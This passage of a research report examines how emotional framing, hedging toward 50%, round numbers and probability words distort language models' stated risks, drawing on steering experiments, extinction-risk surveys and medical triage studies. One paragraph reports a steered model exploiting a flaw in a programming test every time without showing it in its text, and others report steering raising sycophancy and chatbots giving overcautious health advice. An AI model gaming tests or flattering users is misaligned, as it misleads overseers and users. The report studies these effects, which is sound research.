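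The controls provide weaker evidence about what caused the effect. Zhou tested only one random direction at this strength, and the sadness direction made the model unusable at every strength. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the effect is specific to fear or would occur with any unpleasant emotion.

There is also no good evidence that fear made the model worse at telling buildings apart, although d′ fell by 0.49. The model raised no false alarms without steering, and z(0) is infinite, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. If the unsteered model had raised a single false alarm, its corrected d′ would have been 1.03, the same as with fear. The change in c would still have been about −1.27. The negative d′ for the subtracted direction also results from the correction, because sensitivity can't be measured in a model that never raises an alarm.

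### A lower threshold or a higher probability?

Better estimates would more reliably give higher probabilities to unsafe buildings than to safe ones, and d′ would rise. Lowering the threshold only reduces missed dangers at the expense of more false alarms. This can be done without steering, by labelling a building unsafe whenever the unsteered model's probability for that label exceeds a lower threshold. Zhou chose a threshold that produced 38 unsafe labels, as many as with the fear direction. The reported figures imply that 25 of them were correct, compared with 28 under steering. This three-building difference is too small to show that fear improved the model's estimates.

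But a shift in c can come from higher probabilities as well as from a lower threshold. Suppose a model labels a building unsafe when it estimates the risk at more than 50%. If fear raises every estimate by 1.65 in log-odds, the model will label the same buildings unsafe as it would if it kept its old estimates and lowered its threshold to 16%. H and F, and therefore d′ and c, are the same either way, so signal detection theory cannot distinguish the two cases.

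Zhou's procedure narrows this down a little, because it always chose the label with the highest probability. The fear direction changed the labels of 29 buildings from green or yellow to red, so it must have raised the probability of the red (unsafe) label relative to the others in those cases. But the label's probability also reflects caution, as with the eye-disease labels, so it is not a stated probability that a building will collapse. Zhou did not ask for a percentage.

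In Zhou's experiment, the unsteered model's label probabilities were poor. It scored 0.926 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all three labels, where lower is better. Giving each label a probability of one third would have scored 0.667. Zhou doesn't report this score with steering, so the experiment doesn't show whether fear made the probabilities better or worse.

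The effect arose mostly while the model was writing the damage report. When Zhou steered only that stage, the model caught 27 unsafe buildings, almost as many as with steering throughout. When Zhou kept the reports fixed and steered only the final decision, the model caught 11, one more than without steering. A representation of fear may matter more while a model describes a situation than when it draws a conclusion from a finished description. If the same holds for forecasts, a frightened user's message could change which facts the model mentions before it states a probability, and the model would then base the probability on those facts.

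The reports' average severity rose both when Zhou added the fear direction and when Zhou subtracted it, but the verdicts moved in opposite directions, so average severity alone does not explain them. It is still unclear how the changed reports led to the changed verdicts.

A lower threshold for calling a building unsafe can improve the model's decisions. Without steering, the model missed 27 unsafe buildings. With the fear direction, it missed 9 and raised 10 false alarms. That is an improvement unless a false alarm is more than 1.8 times as bad as a missed unsafe building, and in earthquake inspections a miss is usually far worse.

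Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe buildings are. More than half the buildings in the test set were unsafe. If 5% of a town's buildings were unsafe, steering at the same rates would catch about 24 more of them for every 1,000 buildings and raise about 340 more false alarms. It would then be worthwhile only if missing an unsafe building were at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

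A person who asks for a probability can weigh the costs themselves only if the number is the model's honest estimate. A model can give a parent a 1% chance of an emergency and still advise calling the doctor, because a call takes little effort and the danger is serious. If it states 5% as a precaution, the parent may add their own caution and count the same worry twice.

### Representations of emotion in Claude

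In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found similar directions in the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They stress that these directions do not show whether the model feels anything.

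In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a cheerful user writes that they have taken Tylenol, a painkiller, that their pain is gone and that they would like more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The model's "terrified" direction became more active at the higher dose, although the user sounded just as happy. It therefore responds to danger as well as to frightened language.

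If the same is true of the direction in Zhou's model, adding it may have worked like false evidence of danger. That would help explain a rise in the label's probability, but it would also make steering less comparable to a user's tone. A nervous flyer's mood might not change the model's representation of danger, in which case the steering results would overstate the effect of the flyer's fear.

The directions also distinguish the user's emotion from that of the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues compared activations at the end of the user's message with those just before the reply, in eight conversations where the two emotions should differ. The correlation was only 0.11, and the "loving" direction rose before the reply in every conversation. This counts against the simplest form of imitation, in which a model that reads a frightened message then writes like a frightened person, and fits better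 with a model preparing a kind reply. But earlier emotion can persist. When a user said their marriage had been hard lately and then described an anniversary party, the "happy" direction was less active before the reply than when the user said the marriage had been going well, though the party was described identically.

Steering with these directions changed how Claude responded to unlikely beliefs. In one test prompt, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses. When the researchers added the "loving" direction, Claude encouraged the belief and called it a gift. When they subtracted the "calm" direction, Claude told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist at once. Across the whole test, the "happy", "loving" and "calm" directions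 increased sycophancy, while the "afraid" direction made replies harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

The painter's case is close to a question about probability, since a reply that encourages the belief implies that the paintings are more likely to come true. But Sofroniew and colleagues did not ask for a numerical probability in any of these tests. Their results also suggest that warmth and calm can distort an answer as much as fear can, so steering a model towards calm to remove the effect of alarm could make it more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

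Post-training made directions such as "gloomy" and "brooding" more active in Claude and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active, by similar amounts for neutral and emotionally charged prompts. When a lonely user wrote that they no longer needed their family because they had Claude, the model before post-training opened with affection before raising concerns, while the final version was blunter and expressed concern at once. This complicates the reassurance mechanism. At least for this model, post-training did not simply teach it to comfort people, so it may not be safe to assume that every company's raters prefer comforting replies. Gloomier representations do not necessarily produce gloomier forecasts, and nobody has published a comparison of the two.

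Emotion can also change what a model does without changing how it sounds. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a programming task with a speed test that no honest solution could pass. Without steering, it exploited a quirk of the test in 30% of attempts. With slight steering in the "desperate" direction, it did so every time, and its text showed no clear sign of desperation. If stated probabilities respond in the same way, an alarmed model could give an inflated number in a calm reply, and neither the user nor a researcher rating its tone would notice.

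## Probabilities near 0 and 1

Many outcomes people panic about, such as a plane crash or a rare disease, have probabilities below 1%. A framing could make a stated probability that small several times higher while adding less than one percentage point. The table shows what happens when the log-odds of four probabilities rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Before | After | Increase in percentage points | Ratio of after to before |
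|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 | 2.7 |

A researcher who looks only for shifts of five percentage points or more would find the first two and miss the others. They would also miss similar shifts near 100%. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a 99% chance of harm to 99.6%, a change of only 0.6 points, but the chance of escaping the harm falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 270.

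### Scoring small probabilities

If an event has a 1% chance and a model states 3%, the expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0004. The score worsens by the same amount when the model states 52% for an event with a 50% chance, even though 3% is triple the true probability and 52% is only slightly above it.

The *log score* separates the two cases better. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so lower is better, and it is also a proper scoring rule. If the true probability is q and the stated one is p, the expected cost of the error is

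q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Under the logarithmic score, the expected extra penalty is 0.0092 for stating 3% when the true probability is 1%, and 0.0008 for stating 52% when it is 50%. The first penalty is more than eleven times the second. But the score becomes infinite if a single event happens that the model gave 0%, and models that write round numbers do sometimes write 0%.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that stays finite at zero. They study how often a model's top choice for the next token is some particular rare token, which can be as seldom as once in a billion inputs. Their measure of the error is

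B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when p is 0. The constant α sets how heavily the measure penalizes underestimating a risk relative to overestimating it. When α is 0, the measure is half the squared error, and the penalty for stating three times the true probability is nine times the penalty for stating a third of it. When α is 1.5, the two penalties are equal (ignoring ε). When α is 2, the penalty for the underestimate is about twice as large, and neither penalty changes if the true probability is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 100.

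Whatever the value of α, stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, so a hospital especially worried about missed emergencies could penalise underestimates heavily without rewarding a model for exaggerating. But Parulekar and Liu compare each estimate with a known true probability and use that probability to weight each case. With a feverish child, we learn only whether there was an emergency, not how probable it was.

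Checking forecasts of rare events requires many cases, whichever score is used. Estimating an event's log-odds with a standard error of 0.25 takes 16/(q(1 − q)) independent cases, where q is the event's probability. That is 64 cases if the probability is 50%, about 1,600 if it is 1%, and about 16,000 if it is 0.1%. The 100 questions that Schoenegger and colleagues used would be far too few to check a model's 1% forecasts, even if all 100 were about events that rare. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way because there is no frequency to compare them with.

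Researchers can measure the framing gap without knowing whether the event happened. They can ask the same question many times in calm and in panicked wording and compare the answers. They might find that the panicked wording triples the stated probability, even if they can't tell which answer is closer to the truth.

### Hedging towards 50%

Models may also state probabilities that are closer to 50% than their evidence warrants, whatever the user's tone. This raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. In this system, ten copies of a model search the news and make separate forecasts, a supervising model tries to resolve their disagreements, and a formula then moves the result away from 50%.

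In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to estimate whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, so the model estimated the risk of losing it at about 0.13% a week, or roughly 0.6% over the month. The Paris Olympics fell within that month, so a higher figure was reasonable. But the model then lowered its answer further, from 98% to 97%, to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". That one-point cut raised the stated risk of losing the record by half, from 2% to 3%.

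Alur and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the hedging. They found that changing the prompt did little to prevent it, so they corrected the forecasts afterwards by multiplying the log-odds by √3, a value they took from earlier work. This turns 60% into 67% and 20% into 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

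Most of that gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The correction has a much stronger effect near 0% and 100%, where the evidence for it is weakest. It turns 1% into 0.035%, almost 30 times smaller, and it would be hard to tell from the Brier score whether this was an improvement or a bad mistake. Alur and colleagues point out that moving a forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% changes the score by only 0.000024 when the event happens.

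Multiplying the log-odds also multiplies any gap in log-odds between framings. In the example of the feverish child, the answers of 1% and 5% become 0.035% and 0.61%. The difference shrinks from four percentage points to about half a point, but the answer to the panicked framing is now 17 times the answer to the calm one, up from five times. A developer who corrects for hedging should therefore check for effects of tone first.

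Hedging can also hide an effect of alarm. In the formula based on Zhu and Griffiths's suggestion, with a weight of 0.8 on the model's own estimate, estimates of 1% and 5% produce answers of 10.8% and 14%. Hedging shrinks the framing gap from 1.65 to 0.30 in log-odds. A small gap when probabilities are near zero could therefore mean either that alarm had little effect or that hedging hid a larger one.

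The correction's success doesn't prove that individual answers are hedged. Alur and colleagues applied it to averages of several forecasts, and averaging tends to pull a result towards the middle because some forecasters miss evidence that others have found. The combined forecasts of human *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, also scored best with a multiplier of about 1.72, which post-training can't explain.

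Other results, however, suggest that models' forecasts can already be too extreme. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. When the models expressed more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events a chance below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. Its forecasts implied that about 2 of these events would happen, but 7 did. It gave 20 events a chance above 90%, and only 14 happened. Moving these forecasts closer to 0% and 100% would have made them worse.

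Nel's figures for some of the other models are harder to interpret. Nel prompted each model for its confidence that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. If it had been answering "yes" to all the others, it would have been right about 40% of the time, because 40% of the correct answers were "yes". It was right 65% of the time, so it was probably giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, its reported calibration error, the worst of the five models, comes largely from misreading its numbers.

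The two sets of results may also differ because the systems had different information. Nel's test gave the models only the question and the rules for settling it, while the Bridgewater system had access to the news. A forecaster with less information should stay closer to the base rate.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models were fairly well calibrated on events below 10% but overconfident about events they considered likely. When given a narrative prompt instead of a direct one, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The good result below 10% is weaker than it sounds, because a model that gives 6% to events with a 2% chance is only four percentage points off on a calibration chart but overstates the risk threefold.

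### Round numbers and missing decimals

Models also draw most of their stated probabilities from a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and give their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

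A model may use a wider range of numbers when it forecasts events than when it rates its own answers. But a whole-number scale has no values between 0% and 1%, so rounding can shrink or inflate the measured framing gap. If alarm raises a model's estimate from 0.6% to 1.4%, both answers round to 1%, and a gap of 0.85 in log-odds disappears. If alarm raises it from 1.4% to 1.6%, the answers round to 1% and 2%, and a gap of 0.14 becomes 0.70. If the calm answer is 0%, its log-odds are minus infinity and the gap has no meaningful value.

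Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings from 0 to 20 distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than ratings from 0 to 100 did. The 0 to 20 scale is useful for judging a model's answers to test questions, but it would work badly for small risks because its lowest rating above zero would stand for 5%.

Token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail. To get below the 5% floor of the one-digit average, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses two digits of a percentage:

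confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit = d) + Σ d × P(second digit = d)

An estimate computed from the probabilities of each digit can fall to zero, but it can be inaccurate at the low end because the second digit depends on the first. Suppose a model would write "05" 60% of the time and "10" 40% of the time, so that its average is 7%. If it writes "05" and the researcher reads the second digit's probabilities after that 0, the formula adds 4 points for the first digit to 5 for the second and gives 9%. An error of two points would matter little at 50%, but here it inflates the estimate by more than a quarter. The paper acknowledges the problem in a footnote.

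### Words for small chances

Many replies use a word such as "rare" or "unlikely" instead of a number. Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) lists the European Commission's definitions for drug labels, the lowest of which is "very rare", for up to 1 person in 10,000. The models that Jackson and colleagues tested overstated "uncommon" and "common" as well as "rare", even when the simulated patient was calm and the condition was mild.

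| Word | European definition | Average of four models | Excess over the top of the range, in points | Excess in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 4.2% | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11.8% | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 36.2% | 26.2 | 1.6 |

The models' error for "rare" seems to be their smallest in percentage points, but it is their largest in log-odds. A patient who relies on a model to interpret "rare" in a leaflet's list of side effects could believe the risk is at least 40 times higher than the leaflet means. People do no better without a model, since their average estimate for "rare" in earlier studies was 10%. The four models' estimates ranged from 1.6% for Grok 2 to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0.

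Words can mislead in the other direction when the model chooses them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 19 models gave numbers for eleven expressions. They agreed closely with people on "impossible" and "certain", but most gave higher numbers than people do for "unlikely" and "improbable". So if a model calls a side effect unlikely, the reader may assume a smaller chance than the number the model would give, and feel safer than they should. The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people do for "likely" and "probable", and there is only weak evidence that the gap is larger for "unlikely" and "improbable".

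None of the eleven expressions lies between "impossible" and "very unlikely". A model using only those words can't distinguish a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk, so a frightened user who gets a word instead of a number doesn't get the information they need.

The same study converted numbers into words and back. A model received a number from 0 to 100 and chose an expression for it, then in a separate conversation gave a number for that expression. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points, while four small models did worse than if they had always answered 50. An error of 4.5 points matters little near the middle of the scale, but it would turn 1% into 5.5%. The average covers the whole scale, so errors near zero may be smaller.

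The subject of a forecast can also affect the words models choose. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models describe simulated predictions using seven expressions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The predictions were about floods, cancer, severe drug allergies, gambling, restaurants or hikes to see the northern lights. Changing only the subject could affect how well the words matched the probabilities, but the effect shrank when the prompt gave the most likely probability directly instead of a set of samples.

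This experiment comes close to testing the effect of a dreaded subject without an emotional user, but it doesn't show whether dread makes a model's wording stronger or weaker. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues score a model on whether it uses stronger words for higher probabilities within each subject. A model could get a perfect score even if it chose a stronger word for every cancer prediction than for the matching restaurant prediction. The lowest probability in the experiment was 5%.

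### Tests of framing stop short of the extremes

The main experiments on framing use probabilities further from 0 and 1. Cho and Koshiyama limited OptimismBench to scenarios with reasonable estimates between 20% and 80%. Yongsatianchot and Marsella stated chances of 25%, 50% and 75% in their tests of wishful thinking, and Zhang and colleagues used 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to avoid outcomes that were nearly certain to happen or not to happen. These ranges are sensible for finding an effect because the answer has room to move in both directions, but they leave out the probabilities of most disasters.

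The best available evidence for probabilities below 5% is still the experiment by Jackson and colleagues, which doesn't show whether anxious wording raised or lowered the numbers. There seems to be no comparable test of how an alarmed user affects forecasts above 95%.

Results from the middle of the scale do not show how framing affects probabilities near 0 and 1. In OptimismBench, asking GPT-5.4 about failure instead of success raised the implied chance of failure by almost ten percentage points, or 0.39 in log-odds. The same change of wording would raise a 1% risk to about 1.5% if the effect is constant in log-odds, as support theory implies, but to about 11% if it is constant in percentage points. Both assumptions fit the result near 50%, so only a test with small probabilities could decide between them. Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of loss wording on risk ratings varied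 with the stated probability, which is another reason not to extrapolate.

Alarm could do serious harm at either end. Suppose it raises the stated probability of a 0.1% risk to 5%. The user would then believe the risk is 50 times larger than it is, and may reasonably consider tests, treatments or cancelled plans that a risk of 1 in 1,000 would not justify. At the other end, alarm could raise the stated probability of a bad outcome from 95% to 99.9%. The stated chance of avoiding it would fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, and someone might give up on an appeal or an operation that was still worth trying. Both shifts are 4.9 percentage points and 3.96 in log-odds.

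Reassurance could cause the opposite errors. When reassuring a parent, a model might round a 1% risk down to zero, which would remove the parent's reason to watch for warning signs.

A frightened tone could justify only part of such shifts. Multiplying the odds by three, as in the example of the feverish child, would raise 0.1% to 0.3% and 95% to 98.3%. To justify a rise from 0.1% to 5%, panic would have to be more than 50 times as common among people in real danger as among people who are not, far above the factor of about 2.4 from the Copenhagen helpline.

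## What models say about catastrophe, and to frightened users

Outside experiments, people ask models about catastrophes and describe frightening symptoms in their own words. Surveys of models and records of conversations show what answers these people may get. But researchers can't tell how much of an answer is due to the alarm without comparing calm and alarmed versions of the same message.

### One question about human extinction

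In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who disagreed far more. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

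Kauk's survey shows that models agree with each other, but it used a single wording in a flat tone, so it doesn't show whether their answers are stable under framing. A frightened user might get a different number. The 241 answers are also far from independent. The models learned from overlapping text, which may include the researcher survey itself, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. A model that recalls a published figure might repeat it to any user, frightened or not, much as models copied the stated chance in the urn scenarios. That stability would not carry over to a question about a child's fever, which has no published answer.

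Below the question, Kauk listed four possible causes, with examples such as bioterrorism and autonomous weapons, and asked which was most likely. The survey question has no such list. According to support theory, spelling out how an event could happen can make it seem more probable, so the list may explain part of the difference between the models' median of 10% and the researchers' 5%.

The amount of reasoning barely changed the estimate. Compared with a medium setting, maximum reasoning multiplied the odds by 1.07 and no reasoning by 1.05, and both differences could be due to chance. Maximum reasoning raised the upper end of the models' 90% ranges by 2.7 points. The choice of model mattered more. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those priced at $16, a difference of 0.70 in log-odds.

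Kauk's reliability figures suggest that a framing effect would be hard to detect in any one model. A reliability of 0.54 for a single run means that almost half of the variation between single answers is run-to-run noise. Together with the spread between models, this implies that repeated answers from one model have a standard deviation of about four percentage points. If panicked wording raised a model's estimate from 10% to 13%, the difference between one calm and one panicked answer would have a standard deviation of nearly six points, so a single pair would provide almost no evidence about the three-point effect. A researcher would need roughly 30 answers to each wording to have a good chance of detecting it.

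Averaging over many models would make the test much easier. If each of the 241 models answered each wording once, run-to-run noise would give the average shift a standard error of only about 0.4 points. Kauk's whole survey, with five runs at every reasoning setting, cost about $35, so repeating it in a panicked tone would be cheap.

### How wording changed the researchers' answers

The survey that Kauk borrowed from, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), did vary its wording. Each researcher saw only one of three versions of the extinction question.

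| What the question named as the cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers who read about losing control gave higher answers. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the smaller 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

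Researchers in the survey also divided 100% between outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the direct question, although the median was 5% for both. For this question they were told to assume that AI will reach a high level, which should if anything raise the risk. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the highest estimates.

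Effects can be much larger when people have little sense of the scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw example odds of other rare events. Kauk let models use as many decimal places as they needed but gave no such examples, so nobody knows whether the models' 10% estimate would change with them.

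Comparing different groups of people is a much weaker test of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the question with a median in the 40% to 60% range. Besides seeing slightly different wording, the audience had chosen to attend an event about this risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers. The same problem affects any comparison of what a chatbot tells frightened and calm users, because the two groups usually ask about different things.

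### Cautious replies to low-risk worries

In medicine, critics complain that chatbots are too cautious with anxious people. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put 21 health questions to the web versions of ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen. Two members of the team who have or have had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) drew the questions from real and hypothetical worries. One member of the team tagged the replies without seeing which chatbot had written them. The table shows how many replies received each of six tags.

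| Tag | Gemini | Qwen | ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an unnecessary medical visit | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Advises watching for symptoms of an unlikely illness | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Emphasises worst-case outcomes | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Acknowledges that the risk is low | 13 | 21 | 20 |
| Reassures the user directly | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| Offers help with anxiety | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In one question, a dog had passed close by and the user wasn't sure whether it had touched them. Gemini advised washing any area exposed to saliva and contacting medical authorities at once about rabies. ChatGPT and Qwen called the risk very low, though neither mentioned that the worry might be a symptom of anxiety. In another question, a user had chest pain that doctors had judged harmless more than 20 times. Gemini repeated that it was not a medical professional and suggested seeing one, while ChatGPT advised against going to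 the emergency department and explained how to manage anxiety.

These counts show that chatbots can differ a lot on the same worry, but the evidence is limited. A second person tagged ten of the replies, and on some tags, including the one for advice to watch for symptoms, the two taggers agreed no better than chance. Guo and colleagues also tested only for excessive caution, so a chatbot that told everyone not to worry would be dangerous but still get a perfect score on the first three rows of the table.

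The questions had no calm versions, so the chatbots' caution may have come from the users' fear, the mention of rabies or a general habit. Guo and colleagues also did not ask for probabilities, so a chatbot that recommended an unnecessary visit may have overestimated the risk, or estimated it correctly and recommended the visit anyway.

### The cost of missing an emergency

People usually defend caution by arguing that underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, point out that underestimating urgency can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while overestimating it mainly wastes healthcare. When they tested OpenAI's health assistant, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, and too urgent in 83 of 128 responses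 to cases that people could monitor at home. Most of the overcautious responses recommended a routine doctor's appointment, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

The first figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The assistant made no such errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis.

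Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the result also depends on the form of the answer. The original test required one of four letters, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". On their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in free text. On the original emergency cases, however, six models underestimated the urgency more often in free text, in 50% of replies compared with 17% in the original format. All of the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, and 60% of the free-text replies told the patient to seek more urgent care if some further sign was present.

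Guo and colleagues object to conditional advice of this kind, sensible as it is. In one example, a user feared a brain infection from shower water. Gemini called the risk "extremely low" and then told the user to watch for symptoms and seek immediate care if any appeared. A doctor would see this as a reasonable precaution, but it may lead a person with OCD to spend the night checking for symptoms such as a stiff neck.

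*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* contains an example of each mistake. ChatGPT and Gemini both sent a patient with a kidney infection to more urgent care than necessary, and Gemini mentioned that the infection could progress to kidney damage or sepsis. The British health service's online symptom checker handled that case correctly, but it failed to send a patient with acute glaucoma, which can cause blindness, to the emergency department. Both chatbots handled the glaucoma case correctly.

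Guo and colleagues reply that a model need not be cautious with anxious people to keep everyone else safe. An anxious person's wording often reveals the anxiety, so a good enough model could recognise it and respond differently. They cite research suggesting that 30% to 50% of people who look up health questions online have health anxiety. Their argument is weakest where anxiety and illness occur together. The most worried callers to the Copenhagen helpline were admitted to hospital more often, so a model that treated worry as a sign of a harmless condition would miss some serious illnesses.

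### ChatGPT during panic attacks

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) provides the most detailed record of a frightened person's use of a chatbot. Pan has panic disorder, in which sudden attacks of fear can feel like a heart attack, and he studied three years of his own conversations with ChatGPT. The record covers 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms, and he used ChatGPT in 31 of them. He sorted 792 replies by their main role. The most common was explaining a symptom (207), followed by checking whether he needed outside help (155), reassuring him (114), interrupting his compulsive checking (97) and suggesting something to do (63). The rest did not clearly fit any of these roles.

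ChatGPT sometimes reduced one user's fear for a long time. During one attack, his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides of the body, and he later found the same sensation much less frightening. Breathing into a paper bag, which is unsafe according to current guidance, also came up in the conversation.

After he took a prescribed sedative during an attack, ChatGPT listed the drug's serious side effects, and he began to watch for those instead. In another episode, he measured his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour. ChatGPT at first told him whether each reading was dangerous, then pointed out that he was measuring to feel safe and asked him to stop. Psychologists have long argued that reassurance can briefly relieve health anxiety while making the person more likely to seek reassurance again. A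 falsely low probability could therefore calm a frightened user for a few minutes but keep them asking.

This record also shows why tone and evidence are hard to separate outside an experiment. In one conversation, Pan wrote that he thought he was going to die, and ChatGPT suggested a breathing exercise. By the end it was telling him to seek emergency care. His panic may have made the replies more alarmed, but he had also reported a rising heart rate, high blood pressure and a feeling that he would faint if he stood up, and a doctor would have reacted to those too. He took his prescribed sedative and did not go to hospital.

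The account comes from one person, an experienced researcher who already knew a lot about panic and coded all the replies himself. OpenAI also changed the underlying models several times in those three years. His psychiatrist warned that the same reassurance could be risky for someone older or with heart disease. His counsellor worried that ChatGPT would agree with him too readily, which fits the finding that models trained to be warm make more errors with sad users.

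### Advice is not a probability

Whether a recommendation is right depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the probability. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, set out the standard rule. Let p be the probability of an emergency, a the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a missed emergency. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, since it is a mistake only when there is no emergency. Waiting has an expected cost of pm. Acting is therefore better when

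p > a / (a + m)

Doctors call this the threshold model. *How do physicians decide to treat* explains that treating and not treating are equally good at some probability of disease, and that a doctor should treat when the patient's probability is higher.

In the example of the feverish child, suppose that missing an emergency is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary call to the doctor and 30 times as bad as an unnecessary night in the emergency department. The parent should then call if the probability of an emergency is above 0.2% and go to the emergency department if it is above 3.2%. At 1%, the right advice is to call and stay at home. The advice is the same if the parent's panic justifies raising the probability to 2.9%. But a model that overshoots to 5% would send the family to the emergency department.

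Much of the dispute about cautious replies is over how harmful a false alarm (a) and a missed emergency (m) are, and both sides could accept the same probability of an emergency (p). Ramaswamy and colleagues stress how bad it is to miss an emergency. Guo and colleagues argue that a false alarm can do real harm to someone with OCD, because it can lead to more checking, needless tests and more fear. If they are right, a model may have good reason to advise an anxious person differently from a calm one, but no reason to change the probability it states unless the anxiety is evidence about whether there is an emergency.

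Models do not always keep the probability of an event separate from the cost of misjudging it. Yamin and colleagues asked six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, for a probability based on the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave the models the same evidence along with the costs of the two possible mistakes. In one case, about a student who might drop out, unnecessary support cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000. Such costs say nothing about how likely the student is to drop out, but across the cases they shifted the probabilities the models stated. The models also chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. If medical questions have the same effect, the seriousness of missing an emergency could raise the probability a model gives for one.

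Stronger models make decisions that are more consistent with the probabilities they state. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 judgements about each of 500 patients, including the probability of chronic kidney disease, whether to test for it and whether to accept a bet on it. They did the same for a party game and for predictions of social science experiments. The most capable models' probability answers predicted their decisions well. Weaker models' decisions depended more on whether the prompt described the choice as a bet, a probability threshold or a pair of costs. A cautious recommendation from a strong model is therefore some evidence that it assigns a high probability to the bad outcome, although the experiments did not include frightened users.

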